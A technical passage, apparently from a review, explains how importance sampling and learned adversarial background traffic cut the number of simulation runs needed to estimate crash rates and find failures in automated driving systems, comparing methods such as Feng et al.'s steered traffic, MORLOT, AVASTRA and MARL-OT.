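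To estimate the crash rate, the tester runs n scenarios in steered traffic, adds up the weights W of those that end in a crash, and divides the total by n.

In the earlier cut-in example, human drivers cut in at one of every 10,000 opportunities and a quarter of the cut-ins end in a crash, so there is one crash per 40,000 opportunities. Suppose the steered car cuts in on half of the runs. One run in eight then ends in a crash, and each crash has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is 0.125 × 0.0002 = 0.000025, or 1 in 40,000, which matches the rate for human drivers.

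Steering one car reduces the number of runs needed. Feng and colleagues stop testing when the 90% confidence interval extends no more than 30% either side of the estimate. The number of runs this takes is about 30 times the *relative variance*, which is the variance of a single run's result divided by P(A)². In ordinary traffic the relative variance is about 1/P(A), here 40,000, so the tester needs about 1.2 million runs. With the steered car it is 7, so about 210 runs are enough.

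The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning correct on average, as long as q(x) is above zero for every scenario that could end in a crash. If the steered car always cut in, the runs would never include crashes that happen when it stays in its lane, and no weighting could correct for that.

The ideal choice of q would be

$$q^*(x) = \frac{P(A \mid x)\,P(x)}{P(A)}$$

which samples each scenario in proportion to how often it produces a crash in ordinary traffic. If the scenario settles the outcome, every run then ends in a crash with a weight of exactly P(A), and a single run gives the answer. But the formula contains P(A), which is what the tester is trying to find, so in practice q can only approximate q*.

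### How small errors add up

The cost of a poor approximation has a lower bound:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{P(A)^2} = \mathbb{E}_{q^*}\!\left[\frac{q^*(x)}{q(x)}\right] - 1 \;\ge\; e^{D_{KL}(q^* \| q)} - 1$$

The inequality holds because the average of a set of positive numbers is never smaller than the exponential of their average logarithm. The average logarithm of q*/q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure of distance between distributions used as the naturalness penalty.

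A scenario's probability is the product of the probabilities of its choices, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so the divergence adds up choice by choice. Suppose it is 0.01 at each choice, which is a small error, about what results if the ideal policy would brake half the time and the policy in use brakes 43% of the time. Over the 1,064 choices of the eight-vehicle highway search, the total divergence is 10.64, and the bound, e^10.64 − 1, is about 42,000. Over 10 choices, the total is 0.1 and the bound is about 0.1.

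| Choices steered | Divergence per choice | Smallest possible relative variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.7 |
| 1,064 | 0.01 | 42,000 |
| 1,064 | 0.02 | 1.7 billion |
| None (ordinary traffic) | – | 6.3 million |

The last row is for the test vehicle that crashed in 1.58 of every 10 million ordinary runs. Controlling all 1,064 choices with an error of 0.01 per choice might still be more efficient than simulating ordinary traffic, but above about 0.015 it would be less efficient.

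Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, reached the same conclusion with a different argument. They proved that roughly e to the power of the divergence samples are both necessary and sufficient for accurate estimation. *Importance sampling for Bayesian inference* (2026) adds that when the divergence grows in proportion to the number of variables, as it does if the variables are independent, the required sample size grows exponentially with that number.

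According to *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), the real variance can exceed the bound by any amount, because taking logarithms dampens the effect of rare, large weights. Suppose 1% of the crashes in ordinary traffic begin with a manoeuvre that the steered traffic makes only once in a million runs. The divergence is then 0.08 and the bound is 0.09, but the relative variance is about 100. A tester who stops after 20,000 runs has a 98% chance of never seeing that manoeuvre. Missing it makes the estimate 1% too low, which hardly matters. If the same manoeuvre accounted for 30% of crashes, the estimate would be 30% too low, and the confidence interval would not reveal the error.

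*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) points out, however, that importance sampling fails in many dimensions only because the sampling distribution tends to diverge from the original one as variables are added, and that this doesn't have to happen. If a lorry 100 m behind has no effect on whether the test vehicle crashes, the ideal policy for the lorry is its ordinary driving, which adds nothing to the divergence. So the tester can control only the few choices that affect the outcome and let the traffic model make the rest.

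### The naturalistic and adversarial environment

Feng, Yan and colleagues built their 2021 method on this idea and called the result the *naturalistic and adversarial driving environment*. It starts from their traffic model, which draws each vehicle's manoeuvre from recorded frequencies. Once a second, the program does the following:

1. **Exposure.** For each background vehicle near the test vehicle, it looks up the probability that a human driver would make each of the 33 manoeuvres.
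2. **Manoeuvre challenge.** It estimates the probability that each manoeuvre would lead to a crash with the test vehicle.
3. **Criticality.** It multiplies the two, and adds up the products over all the vehicle's manoeuvres.
4. **Principal other vehicle.** The vehicle with the highest total becomes the *principal other vehicle*, provided the total exceeds a threshold, which can be zero. If no vehicle qualifies, everyone drives as usual.
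5. **Mixing.** It draws the principal other vehicle's manoeuvre from a blend of ordinary driving and criticality, and draws everyone else's from ordinary driving.
6. **Weight.** It multiplies the weight of the run by P/q for the manoeuvre that came up.

The blend in the fifth step is

$$q(u \mid s) = \varepsilon\, P(u \mid s) + (1 - \varepsilon)\,\frac{V(u \mid s)}{C(s)}$$

where V is the criticality of one manoeuvre, C is the vehicle's total, and ε is the share left to ordinary driving. Here is an invented vehicle with three options and ε = 0.5:

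| Manoeuvre | Exposure | Challenge | Criticality | New probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.9899 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 | 2.0 |
| Brake hard | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.148 | 0.068 |
| Cut in | 0.0001 | 0.25 | 0.000025 | 0.357 | 0.00028 |

Human drivers brake hard 100 times as often as they cut in, but cutting in is 250 times as dangerous, so the simulation makes the controlled vehicle cut in more often than brake hard. A run in which the vehicle carries on has a weight of 2 because such runs are half as common in the simulation as in human driving.

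Feng, Yan and colleagues calculated the challenge using a surrogate model of the test vehicle. They built it from two standard rule sets from traffic research, one for following another car and one for changing lanes, and made the lane changes partly random. They first used reinforcement learning to calculate the crash probability for every car-following state, which took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. For other situations, they calculated the challenge by looking one step ahead. Suppose a background vehicle ahead on the left moves into the test vehicle's lane. If the surrogate stays in that lane with probability 0.9, and the resulting car-following state has a crash probability of 0.1, the challenge of cutting in is 0.09.

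The surrogate will sometimes be wrong, and ε guards against its errors. If the surrogate gives a deadly manoeuvre zero criticality, the blend still includes that manoeuvre at ε times its ordinary frequency, so the estimate remains unbiased. This protection is weak in practice because the manoeuvre becomes rarer than in ordinary traffic. With ε = 0.5, the principal other vehicle makes it half as often, so the tester has to wait longer to see it.

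### Why the number of bystanders stops mattering

Feng, Yan and colleagues' Theorem 1 splits the variance in two. Let x_c be the choices that the program steers and x all the choices in the scenario. Then

$$\sigma^2 = P(A)^2\, D_{\chi^2}\big(q^*(x_c)\,\|\,q(x_c)\big) + D(x_c \,\|\, x)$$

The first divergence is the average of q*/q minus 1, as in the bound above, but computed only over the steered choices. The second term is the variance that remains because the steered choices don't fully determine whether a crash occurs.

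In the cut-in example, the relative variance of 7 is the sum of 1 from the first term and 6 from the second. The 1 arises because the steered car cuts in only half the time, although every crash begins with a cut-in. The 6 arises because only a quarter of cut-ins end in a crash, depending on factors the tester doesn't control. If the car always cut in, the terms would be 0 and 3.

Adding cars that don't affect the crash changes neither term, so the exponential growth now applies only to the few choices the program controls.

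The theorem requires the steered choices to be independent of all the others. Traffic doesn't meet this condition, because which car becomes the principal other vehicle depends on what every car did earlier, and the cars react to one another. The estimate is still unbiased, since each weight uses the probabilities in force at that moment. The variance formula does rely on independence, so it gives a reason to expect the method to be fast, but experiments are needed to show that it is. The formula also doesn't guarantee that the second term is small, which depends on whether steering one vehicle captures most of what causes crashes.

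### Results for two test vehicles

Feng, Yan and colleagues measured the crash rates of two test vehicles in 400 m runs on a simulated highway. One followed hand-written rules, and the other had learned to drive fast by deep reinforcement learning, with a check that ruled out manoeuvres leading to an immediate crash.

| | Rule-based vehicle | Learned vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between crashes | 513,000 | 1.54 million |
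| Runs needed, ordinary traffic | 43.9 million | 141 million |
| Runs needed, steered traffic | 87,400 | 23,200 |
| Reduction | 500-fold | 6,000-fold |
| Share of nearby manoeuvres changed | 1.7% | 1.5% |

These figures are less exact than they look. To see how much ε matters, Feng, Yan and colleagues repeated the tests ten times for each of three values and averaged the number of runs needed:

| ε | Rule-based vehicle | Learned vehicle |
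|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 185,000 | 9,400 |
| 0.3 | 152,000 | 2,270 |
| 0.5 | 114,000 | 6,010 |

For the learned vehicle, the main result of 23,200 runs is 2.5 to 10 times these averages. The point at which the confidence interval first narrows to 30% is random, because one more crash with a large weight can widen it again, and a test that stops early may miss such a crash. The data therefore support only a rough estimate of the reduction in testing, by a factor of several hundred for the rule-based vehicle and several thousand or more for the learned one.

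Computing time fell by about as much. On 500 processor cores, testing the rule-based vehicle took 19 hours in ordinary traffic and between three and five and a half minutes in steered traffic. Testing the learned vehicle took 2.7 days in ordinary traffic and between 4 and 17 seconds in steered traffic. Calculating the criticalities added only about 10% to the time per run.

The rule-based vehicle was an easy case for the surrogate, because both used the same two rule sets with slightly different settings. A neural network drove the learned vehicle, and the method saved even more runs there, which suggests that the surrogate doesn't have to resemble the test vehicle closely. However, both vehicles drove in the same simple environment, a highway with only car traffic.

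### Learning when to attack

With a fixed ε, the principal other vehicle attacks with the same probability at every critical moment. Suppose a run has ten such moments and that probability is one half. A crash that requires the vehicle to drive normally nine times and attack at the tenth then occurs on average once in 1,024 runs, even if it is the most common way to crash in ordinary traffic.

The ideal probability of attacking is the share of the remaining crash probability that comes from attacking now, the same rule as in Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer's dynamic programming. To compute this share exactly, a tester would need to know the crash probability of every state.

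In their 2023 paper, Feng and colleagues trained a network to estimate the best probability for the principal other vehicle to make its most critical manoeuvre. The network takes the positions and speeds of the vehicles and outputs a probability between 0.001 and 0.999. The criticality formula still picks the vehicle and the manoeuvre, so the network's task is narrower and much easier than in the same paper's failure search, where a network chose manoeuvres for eight vehicles.

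The reward follows from the variance. Because P(A) is fixed, minimising the variance means minimising the average of W² over runs that end in a crash. Let π be the policy in training and π_b the policy that drives the vehicles while the program collects data. Rewriting the average in terms of π_b gives a reward for each run of

$$r(x) = -\,\mathbb{I}_A(x)\; W_{\pi}(x)\; W_{\pi_b}(x)$$

where 𝕀_A is 1 if the test vehicle crashed and 0 if not. A run without a crash earns nothing, and a crash costs points. This is the reverse of a failure search, where a crash earned 20 points. The size of the penalty depends on how rare the crash is under π compared with ordinary traffic. Suppose a crash has a probability of one in ten million in ordinary traffic and one in a thousand under π. Its weight under π is then 0.0001. If training raises the second probability to one in a hundred, the weight, and with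 it the penalty, falls to a tenth. The learner therefore does best by making the crashes that matter for the rate common, and it gains nothing from provoking crashes that ordinary traffic almost never produces.

Most reinforcement learning methods are *on-policy*, meaning that the policy being trained also collects the data. On-policy training goes wrong with this reward. Suppose a crash has a probability of one in a million in ordinary traffic. If π samples it once in a thousand runs, it adds 10⁻⁹ to the average of W². If π samples it once in a billion runs, it adds 10⁻³, a million times as much. But a million runs with this second policy will almost certainly not include the crash, so the observed penalty drops to zero. Neglecting the crash therefore looks like an improvement, and the finished environment underestimates the crash rate.

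Feng and colleagues' Theorem 2 gives the best policy for collecting data, which is proportional to

$$\frac{q^*(x)^2}{q_\pi(x)}$$

Suppose two kinds of crash are equally common in ordinary traffic, but the current policy produces nine of the first kind for every one of the second. The best data for correcting the policy would contain one of the first kind for every nine of the second, but on-policy training collects them in the policy's own nine-to-one ratio.

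The best data policy therefore changes throughout training, and computing it requires q*, so Feng and colleagues used a simple substitute. During data collection, the principal other vehicle makes its critical manoeuvre with a constant probability of 0.01 and otherwise drives as people do. They report that probabilities of 0.05 and 0.1 would also work. Because crashes are rare, they trained only on critical states, as in their failure search.

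On-policy training produced an environment that underestimated the crash rate, although the steep rise in the crash rate during training looked like success. With the separate data policy, the crash rate stayed flat during training, and the finished environment gave the same estimate as ordinary traffic.

In the basic experiment, a rule-based test vehicle drove 400 m on a two-lane highway. Reaching the 30% precision took 190 million runs in ordinary traffic and an average of 91,000 in the learned environment, about 2,100 times fewer. The training program had dropped 95.7% of the runs and 99.78% of the time steps as uncritical. Feng and colleagues then used the same environment, without retraining it, to test a second vehicle, which took about a thousand times fewer runs than in ordinary traffic.

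Each steered crash adds less precision to the estimated crash rate than an ordinary one. The 91,000 steered runs, with about 290 crashes at a rate of 3.21 per thousand, give the same precision as 190 million ordinary runs with about 30 crashes. More steered crashes are needed because their weights vary so much that a few crashes dominate the sum. The relative variance is still about 3,000, so the learned policy is far from the ideal one.

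The 91,000 runs also exclude the program's training runs, although a tester can spread those over every vehicle tested in the same environment. The result can't show that a learned probability works better than a fixed one. The 2021 method needed 87,400 runs for its rule-based vehicle, but it used a different time step and its vehicle crashed about three times as often.

### Whether one vehicle is enough

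The methods in both papers control at most one vehicle at any moment. Both papers call the extension to several vehicles straightforward, but neither carries it out. The limit is supported by the finding that 91.5% of fatal injuries came from crashes of one or two vehicles. There are two reasons to doubt it, both mentioned earlier: that figure leaves out drivers who force a crash and drive on, and the 2023 failure search found a crash that needed three cars.

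Even with this limit, the program can steer several vehicles before a crash, because a different vehicle can become the principal other vehicle a second later. It did this in two crashes from the 2021 paper, steering one car at a time. In the first, the test vehicle changed lanes to avoid a car cutting in and hit another car that was also cutting in. In the second, two cars ahead on the left moved over one after the other, and the test vehicle ran into the back of one.

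Crashes that need two cars to make unusual manoeuvres in the same second are harder to produce by controlling one vehicle. Suppose each manoeuvre has a probability of 1 in 10,000, so that ordinary traffic produces the pair once in 100 million opportunities. If the program makes the first car perform its manoeuvre half the time and leaves the second car alone, the crash occurs once in 20,000 runs. The relative variance is then 20,000, and the tester needs 600,000 runs, compared with about 90 for the same precision if the program controlled both cars this way.

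Even this assumes that the program picks the right car. The manoeuvre challenge covers only the test vehicle and one background vehicle. A car that only blocks the escape lane therefore looks harmless, as it does when Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer split a scene into pairs. The program may never steer that car.

This limitation matters more for finding failures than for estimating crash rates. If the method missed every crash involving three or more vehicles, and these made up 8.5% of crashes for the test vehicle too, the estimated rate would be 8.5% too low, well inside the 30% margin. But a search for failures would miss a whole class of flaws, and if a system handles attacks by a single vehicle well, most of its remaining crashes may be in that class.

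The group has not moved on from one vehicle. In the test that Liu and colleagues described in October 2026, the program still picks the vehicle with the highest criticality and lets all the others drive naturally. (The printed formula multiplies the normalised criticality by 3,000, which can't give a probability, and leaves out the share for ordinary driving. Presumably 3,000 is a limit on how far the program may raise the natural frequency of a manoeuvre.)

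### The reviewers' objections

Three reviewers examined the 2021 paper before publication, and the journal published their reports with the authors' replies.

One of them pointed out that the total crash rate could be correct even if the mix of crash types was wrong, and proposed comparing the recorded sequences of events in ordinary and steered traffic. Feng, Yan and colleagues instead sorted the learned vehicle's crashes into five types: it runs into a car ahead, a car runs into it from behind, or it and another car sideswipe each other while it, the other car or both are changing lanes. After weighting, the rate of each type in steered traffic matched the rate in ordinary traffic to within the 30% precision. They added that the proof of unbiasedness applies to any event, and so to each type of crash.

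The proof does cover this, but checking five crash types is a coarse test. A crash into a car that has just cut in and a crash into a car that brakes suddenly both count as running into a car ahead. In 2,000 km of driving, steered traffic contained many more close cut-ins than ordinary traffic but about as much hard braking, so a tester looking for flaws will see far more close cut-ins than hard braking. The reviewer also wanted evidence that the method finds the kinds of crash that happen on real roads. The authors pointed to the same five types, which come from the US database of fatal crashes, but compared the frequencies only with their own simulated traffic.

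The same reviewer objected that criticality is a hand-made formula, and that a developer could train the next version of a driving system against these fixed attacks and suddenly improve its test result. The authors replied that the background vehicles aren't supposed to defeat the test vehicle, that they had included exposure on purpose, following an international safety standard for rating risk, and that deep reinforcement learning could improve the estimates.

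This doesn't fully answer the objection. A system trained against the environment would avoid the crashes that the formula ranks highly, and its remaining crashes would begin with manoeuvres that the steered vehicle rarely makes. The weights would still make the estimate correct on average, but a reliable estimate would need many more runs, and a tester who stopped at the usual number of runs would probably report too low a rate. The 2023 method has the same weakness because it still uses the formula to choose the vehicle and the manoeuvre.

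The reviewer also asked whether one principal other vehicle is enough, and whether the method would still work with a much larger set of manoeuvres. The authors replied that the theorem sets no limit on the number of steered vehicles, and that other vehicles can still become involved by chance, so a three-vehicle crash may include one steered car and two ordinary ones. That is true, but such crashes then depend on chance, as in the example of the two simultaneous manoeuvres. The authors conceded that their way of learning the criticalities may stop working with a larger set, and again suggested deep reinforcement learning. Two years later, the background vehicles still had the same 33 manoeuvres.

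Another reviewer objected that simulated traffic tends to differ from real traffic, and that no real-world experiment supported the claim of an unbiased result. The authors agreed that all their experiments were simulations and left track tests to later work.

### What an unbiased estimate agrees with

Feng and colleagues use "unbiased" to mean only that their estimates have the same expected value as estimates from the naturalistic driving environment. That environment is itself a model of real driving. If its drivers cut in twice as often as real ones, and every crash begins with a cut-in, the method will quickly converge on twice the true crash rate, with a tight confidence interval.

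The 2023 paper argues that results from the naturalistic environment can represent real-world safety because the environment is built entirely from recorded driving. This claim is too strong, because two environments built from recordings gave crash rates that differed a hundredfold for similar vehicles.

The group's more recent work also adjusts the frequency of human errors until the crashes match real statistics. In the simulated town that Liu and colleagues use, each background driver has some chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. Each round of adjustment can at most halve or double the frequency of an error. After adjustment, the simulated drivers have 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan records.

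The match is good, but the fitting is designed to produce it, so it isn't an independent test. Different mixtures of human error can also produce the same total crash rate. For example, having more drivers who overlook a car beside them and fewer who brake late could leave the crash rate of human drivers unchanged but change that of an automated vehicle, if the vehicle handles late braking well and sideways drift badly.

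Liu and colleagues then estimated the crash rate of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, at 3.01 per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The simulator's earlier paper, *TeraSim*, put the same software at 4.16 per thousand miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. The software may have improved, but most of the change in the ratio comes from the human benchmark, which rose from 1.86 to 3.00 crashes per million miles. At either rate, crashes are frequent enough that rarity is hardly an obstacle to measuring them. Even at the lower rate, ordinary simulated traffic would produce 30 crashes in about 10,000 miles.

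Liu and colleagues attribute the gap between their simulation and the road to the realism of the sensor data and the difficulty of imitating human drivers over long periods. Like *TeraSim*, their simulation gave the software the exact positions of the other cars, so neither estimate includes crashes that begin with a perception error.

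## How far the searches have been shown to scale

Controlling one adversarial vehicle cut the number of simulated runs about 2,000-fold, but only on 400 m of highway and against a simple rule-based driver. The problem gets harder with more adversaries, more manoeuvres for each, longer runs, a more detailed simulator or a wider range of test vehicles. Doubling the length of a run doubles the computing, while an extra adversary multiplies the number of joint manoeuvres by 33, so a method that works on longer runs may still fail with a second adversary. A simulator that renders camera images slows down every step.

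### Longer roads

Feng and colleagues repeated their crash-rate measurement on highway runs of up to 25 km, about the length of an average American commute. These are the results for three lanes:

| Length of one run | Runs needed, ordinary traffic | Runs needed, steered traffic | Speed-up | Total distance, steered traffic | Runs with at least one critical moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 100 million | 44,000 | 2,300 | 17,600 km | 8% |
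| 2 km | 25 million | 17,000 | 1,500 | 34,000 km | 20% |
| 4 km | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 | 18,000 km | 41% |
| 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 | 45,000 km | 91% |

The speed-up was 2,100 on the basic 400 m two-lane road, so extending the road to 25 km reduced it by a little more than half. The speed-up doesn't fall steadily with length, and four lengths are too few to separate a trend from noise.

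In ordinary traffic, the total distance needed stays between 38 and 50 million km, because the test vehicle crashes about equally often per kilometre however the tester divides the driving into runs. In steered traffic, the 25 km runs needed two and a half times the total distance of the 400 m runs, probably because the weights vary more in long runs. At 30 m/s, a 25 km run lasts 14 minutes and contains about 20 critical time steps, while a 400 m run contains fewer than one on average. Each critical step changes the run's weight, even if it has nothing to do with the crash that follows.

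The number of steered choices rose about fifty-fold while the speed-up fell by only about half, which is good evidence that the method copes with longer driving. It isn't evidence about more adversaries, because at every length the network still output one number for one vehicle. Feng and colleagues say they chose such a simple output to keep the training time short. Even so, training used 500 processor cores and 3,500 GB of memory. Their failure search controlled eight vehicles, but only over 400 m.

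### A roundabout and a real car

The same method worked on a simulated copy of a busy four-armed roundabout in Germany. The test needed 8.91 million runs with ordinary traffic and 3,760 with steered traffic, about 2,400 times fewer. Vehicles cross and merge at a roundabout in ways they can't on a highway, so this is better evidence that the method works on different kinds of road than a test on another stretch of highway would be.

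Feng and colleagues then tested a real car, a Lincoln sedan running Autoware, on two test tracks in Michigan. SUMO simulated all the other vehicles, and radio messages passed their positions to the car with an average delay of 33 milliseconds. The estimate reached the usual 30% precision after about 156 tests on a 4 km highway loop and 117 on an urban track. With ordinary traffic, the same precision would have taken 25 million and 21 million tests, more than 100,000 times as many.

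That figure is not comparable with the 2,000-fold one, because the track tests used simpler traffic. With the full traffic models, Feng and colleagues expected to need around 10,000 laps, too many for a university group. They replaced the models with partly random versions of two standard rule sets, one for following cars and one for changing lanes. This simpler traffic probably has fewer ways of causing a crash, which makes it easier to control well.

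The simpler traffic also caused few crashes. If estimating the crash rate to 30% precision takes 25 million laps in ordinary traffic, the car crashes about once in 830,000 laps, or two million miles. In the simulated town that Liu and colleagues built later, another version of Autoware crashed about once in 330 miles. Town driving is harder and the software was different, but a gap that large suggests the traffic model strongly affects the baseline, and therefore any speed-up measured against it.

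The test on a real car covered things that a simulator only approximates, such as steering, braking and finding the car's own position on the track. It didn't cover detection of other vehicles, because the software received their positions by radio.

### Other test vehicles

A tester would like to train the traffic once and use it on every new version of the software. Feng and colleagues reused trained traffic this way once, with the second simulated driver mentioned earlier, and still got a speed-up of about 1,000-fold. They trained the traffic separately in a digital copy of each of the two tracks, so the track results don't show that trained traffic transfers to a new road.

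This method transfers to new test vehicles more easily than most failure searches do, because the criticality formula picks the dangerous manoeuvre and the network only sets how often it is used. The formula relies on a generic model of driving, so little of what the network learns is specific to one test vehicle. An adversary that has learned the quirks of one planner loses more of its effectiveness when the planner changes.

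### Learning compared with random search

Doreste and colleagues' test with random driving showed that ordinary traffic is a weak baseline. A better baseline is a simpler search given the same number of simulations or the same computing time as the method being tested.

The best-documented case is the study that Giamattei and colleagues repeated. It used MORLOT, a learner that Haq, Shin and Briand introduced in *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (2022). MORLOT tries to make a driving system break six requirements, such as keeping its lane, not hitting the car in front and finishing the route in time. It learns a separate table of values for each requirement. At each step it follows the table for the requirement not yet broken that earned the highest reward at the previous step.

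When Giamattei and colleagues repeated the experiment, they gave each method four hours per attempt and made 20 attempts on each of three routes, 720 hours of computing in all. The table shows the average number of violations per attempt:

| Route | MORLOT | Random search, sensors on | Random search, sensors off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
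| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

The last column reproduces the original baseline, which made MORLOT look three to five times as good as random search. That baseline ran random search with the collision sensors off, so the program counted a collision only when the simulator reported a distance of zero between two objects. The reported distance in most real collisions was slightly above zero, so the program missed most of random search's crashes. MORLOT's own code avoided this by setting the distance to zero whenever a sensor detected a collision.

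MORLOT did no better than random search for two reasons. As described earlier, the states in its table almost never recurred. Also, after breaking the easy requirements, it spent the rest of its four hours trying to make the car hit a fixed object such as a traffic light, which neither method ever achieved. It chose this target because the car often passes close to such objects and closeness earns a high reward.

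The deep Q-network that Giamattei and colleagues tried next beat random search on two of the three routes, but by small margins. On the right-turn route, it found at most about two collisions in four hours. The available actions also limited random search. Only four of the 17 actions affect how the car in front moves, and each changes its throttle or steering slightly. Random choices mostly cancel out, so the car drives nearly straight. Giamattei and colleagues suggest offering whole manoeuvres such as "change lane", or holding each action for several steps.

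*Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares two learners that try to make the test vehicle violate several requirements at once. The test vehicle is InterFuser, a neural driving system run in the CARLA simulator, and each background vehicle has six behaviours, such as a lane change or emergency braking. One learner adds the rewards into a single score with equal weights. The other uses a network that takes the weights as an input, so it learns how to attack under any balance of goals. In a pilot study, both learners clearly beat random search.

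In the main comparison, the network with adjustable weights found more violations, and a wider variety of them, while the single score found more severe ones. So a learner can pursue several goals at once and still beat random search, which suggests that MORLOT's failure came from its design rather than the number of goals. However, the evidence for this is a pilot study on one driving system, and Wu and colleagues left random search out of the main experiment.

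### AVASTRA and the cost of training

*Generating Critical Scenarios for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) reports larger gains. Its learner, AVASTRA, changes the weather and time of day and adds vehicles and pedestrians around the test vehicle, taking one action every six seconds. The test vehicle runs Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, in the LGSVL simulator. AVASTRA needs more access than a black-box test allows, because it observes Apollo's internal errors as well as the surroundings. One such error is the gap between the car's estimated and actual positions.

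They compared it with random search and with DeepCollision, an earlier learner that sees less of the scene. The table gives the average number of collisions in 15 test episodes:

| Road | Random search | DeepCollision | AVASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residential junction | 3.2 | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| Sharp corner | 5.4 | 12.6 | 18.9 |
| Wide crossroad | 5.2 | 5.4 | 11.6 |
| Curved boulevard | 7.0 | 10.4 | 13.4 |

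AVASTRA caused 30% to 115% more collisions than DeepCollision, and up to 275% more than random search. Nguyen and colleagues excluded collisions that the car under test could not have avoided, such as another vehicle driving into its side, so the increase isn't just from vehicles ramming the car.

The comparison with random search leaves out the 750 episodes AVASTRA trained for before its 15 test episodes. Random search needs no training. At the rate in the table, it would have found about 160 collisions in 750 more episodes on the first road. AVASTRA would need about 270 test episodes on that road, and about 820 on the fourth, to find as many collisions as random search would in the same total number of episodes. It would catch up sooner if the tester also counted the collisions found during training. Training is worthwhile here for a tester who will run many tests on the same software,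 but perhaps not for one who changes the software every week.

Part of AVASTRA's gain came from hand-written rules that place new vehicles and pedestrians at distances where they threaten the car but leave it room to react. Without these rules, AVASTRA caused 9.0 collisions instead of 18.9, apparently on the sharp corner, where the older learner, DeepCollision, caused 12.6. Unavoidable collisions doubled from 2.2 to 4.4. Good limits on the actions therefore mattered at least as much as a better view of the scene.

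Adding actions didn't increase the number of collisions either. AVASTRA caused 21.0 collisions when it controlled only weather, time of day and pedestrians, and 20.2 when it also controlled vehicles. Nguyen and colleagues still recommend the full list of actions because it produces collisions with vehicles as well as pedestrians.

The 2026 comparisons described earlier don't show that learning is better either. Chang and colleagues' cross-entropy search found more failures per second than their learner, and Humeniuk and colleagues got their best results by combining a learner with a genetic algorithm. Both studies used a single adversary, the setting in which a simple search is most likely to do well.

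### Three adversaries on an equal budget

Simple search should become less competitive as adversaries are added, because the number of possible joint manoeuvres grows rapidly. Liang and Zheng (2025), in *MARL-OT*, tested this with three adversaries in MetaDrive. They gave each of four methods 200 runs on each type of road and repeated the experiment five times.

In the method's first stage, three simulated pursuers learn to surround a fleeing car on an open plane without roads. This takes 15 minutes on one graphics card, because surrounding a car happens far more often than making a good planner crash, which gives the learners plenty of rewards. In the second stage, the trained pursuers drive in MetaDrive, where a program turns their movements into five manoeuvres: accelerate, slow down, brake, and change lane to either side. When a pursuer comes within 3.5 m of the test vehicle, a script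 takes over and performs a dangerous sequence, such as cutting in and then braking.

The baselines were random manoeuvres, a genetic algorithm that plans the manoeuvres in advance, and three learners trained separately without cooperating. The test vehicle used a rule-based planner on four lanes. This is how often it failed:

| Road | Cooperating learners | Separate learners | Genetic algorithm | Random |
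|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 10.1% | 5.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| T-junction | 11.1% | 4.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| Crossroads | 9.3% | 8.2% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Merging lanes | 11.1% | 11.0% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Three sections joined | 13.0% | 7.9% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

Learning did far better than random search on every road, by a factor of about 100 on the straight one. The advantage was smallest where lanes merge, since merging already brings the cars together. Cooperative learners did up to 136% better than separate learners, but almost no better at the merge.

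Several choices favour the cooperating learners. Liang and Zheng count a failure only if at least two surrounding vehicles were close by and contributed to it, so a crash that one adversary causes alone doesn't count. The genetic algorithm seems to have received points only for actual failures, so it had nothing to guide its search until it found one by chance. The separate learners shared the five manoeuvres, but Liang and Zheng don't mention whether they could also trigger the scripts. If they couldn't, some of the gain came from the scripts rather than the cooperation.

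The results also show some transfer, because the pursuers never trained against either planner in the experiment. On four lanes, they caused failures in 19% to 31% of runs against a planner that had learned to drive by reinforcement learning, about twice as often as against the rule-based one. They did worse on wider roads. On the straight road, the rule-based planner failed in 21% of runs with two lanes and 10% with four. Three cars can easily block two lanes but not four, so a wider road may need more adversaries. Liang and Zheng say their method doesn't limit the number of adversaries, but they report results only for three.

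No comparison from 2025 or 2026 with equal simulation budgets appears to control more than three adversaries, although a larger one may exist. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses at most three, against one victim at a simulated junction. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) observes that failure searches often scale poorly when they must choose the paths of several vehicles, and that many search only a few hand-picked variables instead. The evidence that learning beats simple search therefore covers up to three adversaries, and any claim that the advantage keeps growing beyond that is a guess.

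### Detailed simulators and the backward algorithm

A simulator that models sensors, tyres and the whole driving system may take seconds to compute a fraction of a second of traffic. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) therefore search a faster, less detailed simulator first, then use the detailed one only to confirm and adjust the failures they found.

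They use the *backward algorithm*, which trains a policy from one recorded example by starting near its end. Suppose the cheap simulator produced a crash after 50 steps. Training in the detailed simulator goes like this:

1. The program replays the recorded manoeuvres up to step 40 and lets the learner choose the last ten.
2. When the learner causes a crash from there, the program moves the starting point back four steps, to step 36, and training continues.
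3. This repeats until the learner can cause a crash from the beginning.
4. If the program moves the starting point back five times in a row without a crash, it rejects the example as an artefact of the cheap simulator.

Each stage is easy because the learner has already learned how to finish. The first runs are short, so the program can reject many false examples with little computation. The learner still makes random choices, so it can move away from the example when the detailed simulator behaves differently.

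Koren and colleagues tested this on a version of the pedestrian crossing described earlier. They created pairs of simulators that differ in one respect and counted the steps needed to find a collision:

| What the cheap simulator simplifies | Cheap steps | Detailed steps, backward algorithm | Detailed steps, learning from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 25,600 | 19,760 | 44,800 |
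| All quantities rounded to one decimal | 57,200 | 13,320 | 46,800 |
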